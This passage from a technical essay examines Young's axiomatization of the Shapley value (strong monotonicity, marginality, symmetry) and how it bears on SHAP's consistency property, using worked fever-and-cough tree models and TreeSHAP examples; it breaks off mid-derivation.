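The working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) writes $v^i$ for the derivative of a game $v$ with respect to player $i$. If $i$ is not in a set $S$, $v^i(S)$ is the change in worth when $i$ joins; if $i$ is already in $S$, it is the worth that would be lost if $i$ left. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) singles out the Shapley value using the condition that a player should not get less when their contributions $v^i(S)$ to all coalitions rise or stay the same.

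| | Strong monotonicity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | two games $v'$ and $v$ | two models $f'$ and $f$ at one input $x$ |
| If, for every $S$, | $v'^i(S) \ge v^i(S)$ | $\Delta_i f'_x(S) \ge \Delta_i f_x(S)$ |
| then | $\phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v)$ | $\phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x)$ |

As before, $\Delta_i f_x(S)$ stands for $f_x(S)$ minus its value once feature $i$ is removed from $S$. Suppose that every feature is present. Since the baseline cancels from this difference, a set $S$ that contains $i$ gives

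$$\Delta_i f_x(S) = v(S) - v(S \setminus i) = v^i(S).$$

If $S$ does not contain $i$, Lundberg and Lee's inequality reduces to $0 \ge 0$, and Young's is the same as his inequality for $S \cup \{i\}$. Both premises therefore impose the same $2^{n-1}$ inequalities, one for each set of the other features.

The conclusions also match if attributions depend on the model only through its game, which consistency guarantees. If two models have the same game, each feature's contributions are equal in both, so neither of its attributions can be lower than the other and the two must be equal.

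The match is less exact when some features are absent. Suppose an email contains "free" and "winner" but not "refund", and a revised spam filter raises the contribution of "free" for every combination of the words in the email. If the revision also lowers that contribution for combinations that include "refund", the premise of Lundberg and Lee's consistency condition fails, so the condition allows the credit given to "free" to fall. Van Batenburg limits the premise to sets of present features because the model's behavior on absent ones should not matter. His condition is stronger because its premise is easier to meet.

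Both conditions compare signed contributions. Suppose a symptom used to lower a score by 10 and now lowers it by 20. The symptom matters more in the everyday sense, but its contributions have fallen from −10 to −20, so consistency allows its attribution to fall too.

### Marginality

Under strong monotonicity, a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games receives the same payoff in both. If $v^i(S) = w^i(S)$ for every $S$, then $v^i \ge w^i$ gives $\phi_i(v) \ge \phi_i(w)$, and $w^i \ge v^i$ gives the reverse, so $\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(w)$. A player's payoff can thus depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. *Individual contribution and just compensation* (2009) calls this requirement the "marginality principle" and applies it to the share of joint output that goes to each factor of production.

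Shapley's original axioms already imply marginality. If player $i$ has the same marginal contributions in $v$ and $w$, then $i$ is a null player in $v - w$, so $\phi_i(v - w) = 0$. By additivity, $\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(v - w) + \phi_i(w) = \phi_i(w)$. Young considers marginality much weaker than the two axioms that imply it. Marginality is the only part of strong monotonicity that his uniqueness proof needs.

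Marginality allows a payoff to fall when contributions rise. In the sickness score, suppose a rule gives each symptom a weighted sum of its contributions in the two orders, with weight 2 on "fever first" and −1 on "cough first". Fever gets $2 \times 5 - (-3) = 13$ and cough gets −11, which add up to 2, the score for both symptoms. If that score rises to 4, fever's contribution in the "cough first" order rises from −3 to −1 and its other contribution stays at 5, but its payoff falls to 11. The rule therefore satisfies efficiency and marginality but violates strong monotonicity.

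### Fever and cough in two trees

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the best-known example of inconsistency. It compares two decision trees, models that reach an output by testing one feature at a time. Each tree predicts a score from fever and cough, and the four combinations are equally common.

| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
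|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 10 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 90 |

Model B is the same function as Model A, except that it adds 10 points for a cough. Model A's tree splits on fever first and then on cough in both branches, while Model B's tree splits on cough first and then on fever. The order changes because cough is now the more informative feature.

For a patient with both symptoms, the output in Model A rises from an average of 20 to 80. Knowing only one symptom, whichever it is, gives an expected output of 40, so each symptom contributes 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. In Model B the average is 25, and the expected output is 45 with only fever known and 50 with only cough known. Cough's contributions have risen to 25 and 45, while fever's are still 20 and 40. The leaf values yield these scores:

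| Method | Fever, A | Fever, B | Cough, A | Cough, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

SHAP raises cough's score by 5 and leaves fever's alone. The other three methods lower cough's score, although cough matters more in Model B.

The Saabas method, an unpublished heuristic by Ando Saabas, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. In Model A, the expected output rises from 20 to 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. In Model B, it rises from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Fever's score doubles even though none of its marginal contributions changed, which violates marginality.

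Gain measures how much a feature's splits reduce the prediction error over the whole dataset. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses mean squared error in an earlier version of the example. In Model A, the error falls from 1,200 to 800 after the fever split and then to 0; in Model B, it falls from 1,425 to 800 after the cough split and then to 0. Split count is the number of splits on each feature. Neither measure explains a single prediction, so calling them inconsistent extends the property by analogy. The analogy is fair because practitioners use both to judge how much a model relies on a feature. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over the four kinds of patient gives a global measure without this defect. From Model A to Model B, fever stays at 20 and cough rises from 20 to 25.

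Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trace the failure of the Saabas method to its use of a single order. They argue that because its values differ from SHAP values, the method "must violate consistency". That inference relies on the uniqueness theorem without symmetry, and the two trees show why it fails:

| Rule | Fever, A | Fever, B | Cough, A | Cough, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
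| Always fever first | 20 | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Always cough first | 40 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

A rule with a fixed feature order is consistent because it always gives each feature its marginal contribution to the same set of preceding features. The Saabas method is inconsistent because it takes its order from the tree, and that order differs between Model A and Model B.

The fixed-order rules also show that consistency alone does not guarantee sound comparisons between two features in one model, although Lundberg and colleagues write in both tree papers that it makes such comparisons meaningful. In Model B, cough contributes more than fever does in the same position, whether first or second, yet the rule "always cough first" gives cough 25 and fever 40. Symmetry is also needed to guarantee that cough gets at least as much as fever.

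The Saabas method also violates symmetry when a tree represents an AND of several features. Suppose the output is 80 if three independent symptoms are all present and 0 otherwise, and each symptom occurs in half of the patients. For a patient with all three, the expected output rises from 10 at the root to 20, 40 and then 80, so the features get 10, 20 and 40 in the order they appear on the path. The features play identical roles in the function, so the Shapley value gives each about 23.3. Lundberg and colleagues prove that Saabas values approach SHAP values for an infinite collection of fully grown, completely random trees on binary features, because every order then occurs equally often. Ordinary training doesn't meet these conditions, since it produces finitely many trees and the splits are not completely random.

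For their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people Model A and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal division, which is also relevant to symmetry. Because the participants saw only one model, the survey did not test whether people find consistency reasonable.

### Coalitional monotonicity and other lookalikes

Young's 1985 paper also contains coalitional monotonicity, a weaker condition than strong monotonicity. As Khmelnitskaya (1999) states it in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, if the worth of some sets containing $i$ rises, no such set loses worth, and every set without $i$ keeps its worth, then $i$'s payoff must not fall. Strong monotonicity implies this condition because all of $i$'s marginal contributions then rise or stay the same. Unlike coalitional monotonicity, it also covers cases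 where the worth of sets without $i$ changes.

Efficiency, symmetry and coalitional monotonicity do not single out the Shapley value, because dividing $v(N)$ equally among all players also satisfies them. In the two trees, equal division gives fever 30 in Model A and 32.5 in Model B. Strong monotonicity prohibits the 2.5-point drop from B to A because fever's contributions are identical in both models, but coalitional monotonicity permits it because the worth of cough alone also changes.

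Coalitional monotonicity and marginality together imply strong monotonicity. Suppose $i$'s marginal contributions are at least as large in $v'$ as in $v$. Let $w$ be the game that agrees with $v$ on every set without $i$ and gives $i$ the same marginal contributions as $v'$. Then $\phi_i(w) \ge \phi_i(v)$ by coalitional monotonicity and $\phi_i(w) = \phi_i(v')$ by marginality, so $\phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v)$. Strong monotonicity also implies both conditions, so it is equivalent to the two together.

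Coalitional monotonicity still rules out some attractive solutions. One may want payoffs in the core, meaning that no group of players gets less in total than it could obtain alone. According to *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998), Young showed in 1985 that with five or more players, no coalitionally monotonic rule always picks such payoffs. The 1998 note extends the result to four players and finds infinitely many rules that meet both requirements for three. An even weaker condition, which Young credits to Nimrod Megiddo, requires only that no player's payoff fall when $v(N)$ rises and the worth of every smaller set stays the same.

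Game theorists also use "consistency" for an unrelated property of payoff rules that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 1989. Suppose some players leave with the payoffs a rule assigns them, and the remaining players play a reduced game. In that game, a set of remaining players is worth what it could obtain together with the departed players, minus what the rule would give the departed players if only those two groups played. The rule is consistent in this sense if the remaining players get the same payoffs in the reduced game as in the original game.

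The Shapley value also has this property, which Fisher's COVID-19 example illustrates. If we remove the missing cough, the reduced game has only the fever and the swab. The missing cough and the fever together raise the estimate by 0.05. In a game between only those two facts, the missing cough would get −0.05, so the fever alone is worth 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10 in the reduced game. By the same calculation, the swab alone is worth 0.87, and the fever and swab together are worth about 0.913. The Shapley value of this reduced game is about 0.072 for the fever and 0.842 for the swab, the same as in the full game. Hart and Mas-Colell's property relates a game to smaller games derived from it, whereas Lundberg and Lee's relates two models with the same features.

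Demand monotonicity, a term from the theory of cost sharing, concerns how a feature's attribution changes with its value while the model stays the same. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defines it for models whose output never falls when feature $i$ rises. For such a model, raising $i$ in the input must not lower the attribution of $i$.

If absent features take fixed reference values, demand monotonicity follows from consistency. Raising feature $i$ leaves the output unchanged for every set without $i$ and cannot lower it for any set with $i$, so none of $i$'s contributions falls. This argument fails if conditional expectations replace the fixed values. Suppose a score adds 1 point for a headache and 10 for a rash, and that 45% of patients have only a headache, 45% only a rash, 5% both and 5% neither. For a patient with neither symptom, the headache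 feature gets an attribution of 1.3, because a rash is more likely without a headache. For a patient with only a headache, it gets −1.7, so its attribution falls by 3 even though the headache adds 1 point to the score.

### Comparing value functions

The same patients show why it can be misleading to treat consistency as a property of models. A simpler score could count only the headache. A headache would then add 1 point to both scores, with or without a rash, so one might expect it to get the same credit under both for a patient with a headache and no rash.

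With conditional expectations, the headache gets an attribution of 0.3 under the simple score and −1.7 under the one that also counts the rash. This doesn't violate consistency, because the headache's contribution drops when it is the first symptom learned, so the premise of consistency fails. Under the simple score, learning of the headache raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, a contribution of 0.5. Under the other score, it lowers the expected output from 5.5 to 2, a contribution of −3.5, because a rash becomes unlikely. If symptoms not yet known are instead treated as absent, the headache contributes 1 and gets an attribution of 1 under both scores.

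Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Shapley's axioms still hold when the value function comes from conditional expectations, but that they then have no natural interpretation. Whether "the feature matters more" in the sense of consistency depends on how absent features are filled in as well as on the model, so the axioms are not statements about the model alone, as people want to read them.

Lundberg and Lee's definition of consistency compares $f_x$ and $f'_x$ under a single mapping $h_x$. If a developer retrains a model and also changes the reference data that fills in for missing features, the mapping changes too, so an attribution may fall even though the new model responds more strongly to the feature.

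### TreeSHAP's dependence on the tree

TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm for tree models, can change the filler without anyone choosing to do so. Its original version is path-dependent. To find the expected output for a set of known features, it follows the matching branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and averages them, weighted by the share of training samples that went each way. The method needs no extra data and is fast. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

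The averages depend on the order of the splits. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, give an example with two trees that compute the same function. The output is 2.03 if $x_2$ is negative. If $x_2$ is positive, the output is 1 for negative $x_1$ and 2 for positive $x_1$. The training data are distributed as follows:

| | $x_1$ negative | $x_1$ positive |
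|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ negative | 33% | 1% |
| $x_2$ positive | 27% | 39% |

One tree splits on $x_2$ at the root and the other on $x_1$. For an input with negative $x_1$ and positive $x_2$, both trees output 1, while the average output is about 1.740. The next table adds two methods that fill in absent features using only the function and the data. One draws the absent feature independently of the known one, and the other draws it conditional on the known feature's sign.

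| Treatment of the unknown feature | Value, only $x_1$ known | Value, only $x_2$ known | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, $x_2$ at the root | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| TreeSHAP, $x_1$ at the root | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Independent draw | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditioning on the sign | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

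Each pair of attributions adds up to −0.740, so a check of local accuracy finds no problem, but the two trees rank the features in opposite orders. The middle columns show why. TreeSHAP conditions correctly on the feature at the root, since knowing it selects a branch with the right mix of training samples. For the other feature, it averages over the root split as if the two features were independent. The value function therefore mixes two fillers, and the shape of the tree determines the mixture.

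Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that both root splits fit the data almost equally well, so training could plausibly produce either tree. The reversal affects at least the 27% of data points in that region. Because the example is constructed, it doesn't show how often rankings flip in deployed models. The problem disappears when the features are independent, but real features seldom are.

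Path-dependent TreeSHAP is therefore consistent only in a restricted sense. It computes the exact Shapley values of the tree's own value function, so if a feature's contributions under that function do not fall, neither does its attribution. If consistency is judged by the function the model computes, TreeSHAP can fail in the same way as the Saabas method. For example, adding 0.1 to the output whenever $x_2$ is positive, starting from the tree with $x_2$ at the root, raises every contribution of $x_2$ for the input above under either of the two tree-independent fillers. If retraining also moves $x_1$ to the root, TreeSHAP's attribution to $x_2$ still falls from −0.250 to about −0.409.

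In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues presented path-dependent TreeSHAP as a method that estimates conditional expectations and guarantees consistency. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the feature distribution it assumes is "the distribution generated by the tree". That answer is accurate, but it means the method can assume different feature distributions for two trees with identical outputs. DeepLIFT's attributions can similarly depend on how a neural network computes its function.

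A second version, interventional TreeSHAP, fills in absent features from a background dataset, ignoring the values of the present ones. Its attributions depend only on the model's outputs and the chosen data, so both of Filom and colleagues' trees get the values in the "independent draw" row when the background data match the training data. It needs more computation than tree traversal, and the amount grows with the size of the background dataset. Tree traversal was the default in 2019, but Filom and colleagues report that the SHAP library's later documentation lists the interventional version as the default.

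## Why Young's axioms leave only the Shapley value

Strong monotonicity alone permits many rules, including the one that always credits fever first and the one that always credits cough first. Young proved in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985) that, among rules defined for all games on a given set of players, only the Shapley value is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. He assumed neither additivity nor the null-player axiom.

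The Shapley value satisfies Young's axioms. In particular, it adds up a player's marginal contributions with positive weights, so it cannot fall if none of them falls. Proving that no other rule satisfies the axioms takes an induction, which Young had already worked out in his 1982 working paper. His symmetry axiom requires that if the players are renamed, each keeps the same payoff under the new name. Requiring equal payoffs for players with equal contributions is weaker in general, but van Batenburg proves that the two requirements are equivalent for strongly monotonic rules.

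### Unanimity games

For a non-empty set $R$ of players, the unanimity game $u_R$ is worth 1 to any set that includes all of $R$ and 0 to any other set. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way:

$$v = \sum_{\varnothing \ne R \subseteq N} c_R\, u_R, \qquad c_R = v(R) - \sum_{\varnothing \ne T \subsetneq R} c_T$$

The coefficient $c_R$ is the part of $R$'s worth that its smaller subsets do not account for. In the sickness score, fever and cough each have a coefficient of 5, and the pair's coefficient is $2 - 5 - 5 = -8$. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the members of its set, so $\phi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} c_R/|R|$, which gives fever $5 - 8/2 = 1$.

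Additivity, one of Shapley's own axioms, let us divide these same three pieces separately. Young does not assume additivity, so he removes one piece at a time and looks for players whose marginal contributions stay the same.

In *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values*, Besner (2019) credits Casajus and Huettner with the lemma that a player has the same marginal contributions in two games exactly when the coefficients of all sets containing that player are the same in both games. Fever's marginal contributions of 5 and −3 are $c_{\text{fever}}$ and $c_{\text{fever}} + c_{\text{both}}$. Neither includes the coefficient of cough alone, so removing that term cannot affect fever's payoff under a rule that satisfies marginality.

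### The induction

The induction is on the number of non-zero coefficients. In the zero game there are none, and all players are interchangeable. Symmetry gives them equal payoffs and efficiency makes the total 0, so each gets 0. (By marginality, a player whose contributions are all zero then gets 0 in every game, which is the null-player axiom.)

Now suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value on every game with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients, and let $v$ be a game with $k + 1$ such coefficients. Let $R$ be the set of players who belong to every set with a non-zero coefficient in $v$.

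- If player $i$ is outside $R$, some set $T$ with $c_T \ne 0$ does not contain $i$. Removing the term $c_T u_T$ leaves a game $w$ with $k$ terms in which $i$ has the same marginal contributions as in $v$. By marginality $\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(w)$, and by assumption $\phi_i(w)$ is $i$'s Shapley value in $w$. That equals $i$'s Shapley value in $v$, since the Shapley value also depends only on $i$'s contributions.
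- If players $i$ and $j$ are both in $R$, any set that lacks either of them is worth 0. So $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\}) = 0$ for every $S$ that contains neither, and symmetry gives them equal payoffs. By efficiency, the members of $R$ share equally whatever the other players leave of $v(N)$. The Shapley value divides this remainder in the same way.

The rule therefore agrees with the Shapley value on $v$ too, and so on every game.

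The proof uses symmetry twice, for the zero game and for the shared remainder. Without symmetry, a rule could add 1 to fever's payoff and subtract 1 from cough's in every game, or give all of the −8 to one symptom. When $R$ has only one member, efficiency alone determines how the remainder is allocated.

### Two worked examples

For the sickness score, the proof goes through simpler games, from the top row of this table to the bottom one:

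| Game | Fever alone | Cough alone | Both | Fever's payoff | Cough's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-8u_{\text{both}}$ | 0 | 0 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| $5u_{\text{fever}} - 8u_{\text{both}}$ | 5 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| $5u_{\text{cough}} - 8u_{\text{both}}$ | 0 | 5 | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| Full game | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, symmetry and efficiency give each symptom −4. Cough's contributions are 0 and −8 in both the first and second rows, so it still gets −4 in the second. Efficiency then leaves $-3 - (-4) = 1$ for fever. Fever's contributions are 5 and −3 in both the second row and the full game, so it gets 1 in the full game too. The same argument from the third row gives cough 1.

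We don't need the zero game here because the −8 term involves both symptoms. If the patient with both symptoms scored 10, we would need it to find cough's payoff in the game $5u_{\text{fever}}$.

The proof looks longer than necessary for the sickness score because the two symptoms are symmetric from the start. Fisher's COVID-19 example, with a fever, a positive swab and no cough, has no symmetry that would shorten the proof. Its coefficients are 0.10 for the fever, 0.86 for the swab, −0.05 for the missing cough, −0.07 for fever and swab, 0.02 for swab and missing cough, 0 for fever and missing cough, and 0.02 for all three.

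To find the fever's payoff, remove every term that does not involve the fever. This leaves

$$0.10\,u_{\text{fever}} - 0.07\,u_{\text{fever, swab}} + 0.02\,u_{\text{all}}$$

which has a total of 0.05. The fever is in every term, so it gets what the other two features leave. The missing cough appears only in the last term, which the three features share equally, so it gets $0.02/3$, or $0.04/6$. For the swab, remove the first term. The swab and the fever are then symmetric, and they share the −0.05 that remains in total, less the $0.04/6$ for the missing cough. That is $-0.17/6$ each. In the three-term game the fever therefore gets $0.05 - 0.04/6 + 0.17/6 = 0.43/6$, the same number as the average over orders.

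### Marginality does the work

The induction uses only the case where a player's contributions are equal in two games, not the case where they rise, so efficiency, symmetry and marginality are enough. Besner concludes that symmetry makes the monotone part of strong monotonicity redundant. The rule that weighted the two orders by 2 and −1 shows that this part is not redundant without symmetry.

Young kept the stronger axiom because it "seems to be the most relevant to actual applications" (quoted in Besner). It is certainly easier to justify, since few people would defend a method that lowers a feature's attribution when the model comes to rely on it more. But uniqueness requires accepting that a feature's attribution cannot change in either direction unless its own marginal contributions change.

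Van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2011), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, consider strong monotonicity a very strong requirement, because it applies whether there is more or less to distribute. Under their weaker version, a player's payoff must not fall if neither the player's contributions nor $v(N)$ falls. Any mixture of the Shapley value and equal division satisfies this version. In the two trees for fever and cough, an even mixture gives fever 30 in Model A and 31.25 in Model B, only because cough raised the total from 60 to 65. The mixture is efficient, symmetric and additive, and violates only one of Young's conditions, the one about contributions.

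A group of people may have good reasons to let everyone share in a gain that one member produced. It is hard to think of such a reason for features, and an attribution that rises because another feature became more important seems less informative to me. Marginality is a reasonable requirement for features, but it is a real restriction.

### Which games the theorem needs

The proof derives the payoffs in one game from the payoffs in other games, so the rule has to cover those games too. If it covers too few, uniqueness fails. Suppose a developer considers only models in which fever alone scores 5 and cough alone scores 4, while the score for both can be anything. The two symptoms are never symmetric, so the symmetry axiom never applies. A rule that always credits fever first, giving it 5 and cough the rest, then satisfies all of Young's axioms.

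Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only on games built by adding and subtracting the original game and its subgames. A subgame counts only the members of some fixed set of players. For the sickness score, the subgames for fever and cough alone are $5u_{\text{fever}}$ and $5u_{\text{cough}}$. Subtracting both from the full game leaves $-8u_{\text{both}}$, so all the games in the first table can be built this way.

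Restricting the class can also interfere with the proof without making the theorem false. Young's 1982 version concerns superadditive games, in which two disjoint sets are never worth more apart than together. The sickness score is not superadditive, since $5 + 5 > 2$, but the 1985 theorem covers it. Removing a term can turn a superadditive game into one that isn't. For example, let three players be worth 1 whenever at least two of them are present. Each pair has coefficient 1 and the full set has −2. Without the term for players 1 and 2, the full set is worth 0, while players 1 and 3 are still worth 1. Young avoids this by writing each game as a symmetric game minus unanimity games with positive coefficients. Each step of his induction then adds back one of the subtracted terms, which keeps the game superadditive.

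Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a proof without unanimity games. Instead of removing terms, he changes the game so that more and more players become symmetric, while one player at a time keeps the same contributions. His example has three players who are each worth 0 alone:

| Game | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All | Symmetric players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
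| First | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | none |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 and 2 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | all |

In the third game, everyone gets 1. Player 3 has the same contributions in the second game as in the third, so player 3 also gets 1 in the second. That leaves 3 for players 1 and 2, who are symmetric and get 1.5 each. Player 2 has the same contributions in the first game as in the second, so player 2 also gets 1.5 in the first. Similar arguments determine the other players' payoffs.

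The proof works for any class of games in which such a next game always exists, which Pintér calls an M-closed class. He shows that the classes of additive, monotone, convex and concave games are M-closed, among others. For models, this means that Young's axioms still leave only the Shapley value when a rule covers only models without interactions, or only models in which adding a feature never lowers the output.

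Young's uniqueness result also holds when adding a feature always raises the output. Shapley's original axioms do not single out the Shapley value in this case, because no feature is a null player. The null-player axiom therefore excludes nothing, and equal division also satisfies the other three axioms.

Young's theorem can still hold for a class of games that is not M-closed. Superadditive games with four or more players fail Pintér's condition, yet the theorem holds for them. Khmelnitskaya (2003), in *Shapley value for constant-sum games*, proves it for games in which the worths of any set of players and its complement add up to the same total. Pintér notes that each known method of proof works in some cases where the others don't.

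### Models that cannot produce every game

Van Batenburg's way of building a model for every game works only if the mapping $h_x$ is injective, meaning that it sends different sets of present features to different model inputs. He therefore requires injectivity and argues that most mappings have it, because there are finitely many sets and uncountably many possible inputs.

Exceptions are common in practice. A word count may already be zero when zero is the filler, or a region of an image may already be black when black is the filler. Such a feature has marginal contributions of zero under every model, as does a temperature equal to its filler value.

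Uniqueness still holds when a feature equals its filler. By marginality, the feature must receive the same attribution under every model. That attribution is 0 because a constant model gives the zero game. Every set that contains the feature has coefficient zero, and this remains true when terms are removed, so Young's induction works unchanged for the other features. Injectivity simplifies the translation between models and games, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it when the only coincidences are features equal to their fillers.

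Bounded outputs raise a different problem. Van Batenburg's models may output any real number, but a classifier may be limited to probabilities. Suppose a sickness score must lie between 0 and 5, and a model gives 0 for neither symptom, 5 for fever alone, 4 for cough alone and 2 for both. The coefficients are 5 for fever, 4 for cough and −7 for the two together. Removing the cough term leaves a game with value 5 for fever alone and −2 for both symptoms. These two values differ by 7, so no model with scores between 0 and 5 can produce them, whatever its baseline.

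Pintér's method avoids the obstacle here. A model that gives 0, 5, 5 and 3 stays on the scale and leaves fever's contributions at 5 and −2. The two symptoms are symmetric in this model, so each gets 1.5. Fever therefore gets 1.5 in the original model too, and cough gets the remaining 0.5. With two features, the method always works for at least one, and efficiency determines the other's value. If it failed for both, the scores for fever alone and cough alone would differ by more than the width of the scale.

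With more features, the theorem still holds if the outputs can take any value strictly between the two bounds, like the probabilities from a logistic model. We can prove this by changing coefficients slightly instead of removing whole terms. Let $d_i$ be the rule's payoff to feature $i$ minus the feature's Shapley value. Efficiency makes these differences sum to zero, and marginality makes $d_i$ depend only on the coefficients of sets that contain $i$.

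A small change in the coefficient of $\{i\}$ can affect only $d_i$. Since the total must stay at zero, $d_i$ does not change. A small change in the coefficient of $\{i, j\}$ can affect only $d_i$ and $d_j$, by opposite amounts. The size of this effect cannot depend on the coefficient of any set that lacks $i$ or $j$, because at least one of $d_i$ and $d_j$ does not depend on that coefficient. The effect is therefore the same size in the average of the original game and a copy with $i$ and $j$ swapped. That game stays within the bounds, and $i$ and $j$ are symmetric in it, so $d_i$ and $d_j$ must change by equal amounts. Since these amounts are also opposite, they are zero. The same argument works for larger sets, with more bookkeeping. Every $d_i$ therefore keeps the value it has in the zero game, which is 0.

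## Symmetry, the premise left out of the theorem

Young's proof uses symmetry wherever several players must share an amount that none of them produces without the others. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of Theorem 1 because they believed they could prove it redundant for explanations, but their proof fails. Infinitely many rules other than the Shapley value satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and for two features one can write all of them down.

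### Where the redundancy proof fails

In the supplement to their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee tried to show that any consistent rule must give two features $i$ and $j$ equal attributions if they make the same contribution to every set of the other features. According to Van Batenburg, the mistake comes just before the supplement's equation 9, where Lundberg and Lee swap $i$ and $j$, because the swap already requires symmetry. Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, objects to the same equation because it holds only if the names of the features cannot affect the explanation, a condition that game theorists call anonymity.

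Let $f$ be the sickness score and $f'$ the same score with fever and cough exchanged. The score treats the two symptoms alike, so $f'$ and $f$ are the same function, and consistency gives $\phi_{\text{fever}}(f') = \phi_{\text{fever}}(f)$. To conclude that fever and cough get equal attributions, one also needs $\phi_{\text{fever}}(f') = \phi_{\text{cough}}(f)$. In other words, exchanging the two features in the model must also exchange their attributions. Consistency does not imply this, because it only compares the same feature's attributions under two models.

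Young used a form of symmetry called anonymity, which requires players who exchange roles to exchange payoffs too. It is stronger than symmetry as defined here, which requires only that interchangeable players receive equal payoffs. For example, a rule that divides the total equally between fever and cough when they are interchangeable, and otherwise gives everything to fever, is symmetric but not anonymous. If fever alone scores 5, cough alone 4 and both together 6, the rule gives fever 6. If the two exchange roles, so that fever alone scores 4 and cough alone 5, the rule still gives fever 6, whereas anonymity requires cough to get 6.

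Fisher points out that the supplement therefore assumes something stronger than the axiom it was supposed to make unnecessary. Van Batenburg proves that the two conditions are equivalent for consistent rules, so the supplement in effect assumes what it is meant to prove.

Fisher thanks Lundberg for his help with the comment. That makes a simple misreading of the proof less likely, though it is not a retraction. Sarpong and Commey still state the original version of the theorem, without symmetry, in their 2026 survey.

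### Rules that are not the Shapley value

Each rule below assigns 0 to absent features, so it satisfies missingness, and sets $\phi_0$ to the baseline. Only consistency and the sum required by local accuracy remain to be checked.

The simplest counterexample adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change in the model's output when it is added. With fever first, fever gets 5 and cough gets −3, which add up to the score of 2. Like the fixed-order rules for the two decision trees, this rule is consistent. If the score for both symptoms rises from 2 to 4, cough's attribution rises from −3 to −1 and fever's stays at 5. Van Batenburg uses a rule of this kind on a model that outputs 1 for either feature alone and 3 for both. His rule adds the second feature before the first, so the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, although the two are interchangeable.

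The order can differ between patients, because consistency compares two models at the same input and the other properties concern one input at a time. A rule could credit fever first for one patient and cough first for the next.

Fisher proves that any weighted average of fixed-order rules is also locally accurate and consistent, as long as the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The attributions have the right sum in every order and therefore on average, and a weighted average cannot fall if none of its terms falls. If "fever first" has weight ¾, fever gets $\tfrac34 \times 5 + \tfrac14 \times (-3) = 3$ and cough gets −1.

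Another rule takes the Shapley values and adds constants that sum to zero, as Besner does with +1 for one player and −1 for the other. For the sickness score, fever then gets 2 and cough gets 0. The constants cancel in any comparison of two models, so the rule is still consistent. But for a model that always outputs 7, fever gets 1 and cough gets −1, even though neither symptom affects the output. Missingness doesn't prevent this because both symptoms are present.

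The last counterexample gives fever the larger of its two marginal contributions and cough the smaller of its two. (Khmelnitskaya (1999) uses the same rule with the roles reversed.) In the sickness score, both symptoms have contributions of 5 and −3, so fever gets 5 and cough gets −3. In a model that outputs 80 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise, each symptom contributes 0 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so fever gets 80 and cough gets 0.

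The two amounts always add up to the total, because the order in which fever contributes more is also the order in which cough contributes less. The rule is consistent, since neither the larger nor the smaller of two numbers can fall if both numbers stay the same or rise. It also gives 0 to a feature that contributes nothing. But no fixed weights on the orders produce the rule, because its result for the sickness score requires all the weight on "fever first" and its result for the other model requires all of it on "cough first".

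### All the rules for two features

These rules differ only in how they divide the interaction between the two features. Write

$$I = v(\{\text{fever}, \text{cough}\}) - v(\{\text{fever}\}) - v(\{\text{cough}\})$$

for the interaction, which is the pair's coefficient in the sum of unanimity games. It is −8 in the sickness score and 80 in the second model. Fever's two marginal contributions are $v(\{\text{fever}\})$ and $v(\{\text{fever}\}) + I$, and cough's have the same form.

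By consistency, fever's attribution can depend only on $v(\{\text{fever}\})$ and $I$, and cough's only on $v(\{\text{cough}\})$ and $I$. Local accuracy requires

$$\bigl[\phi_{\text{fever}} - v(\{\text{fever}\})\bigr] + \bigl[\phi_{\text{cough}} - v(\{\text{cough}\})\bigr] = I.$$

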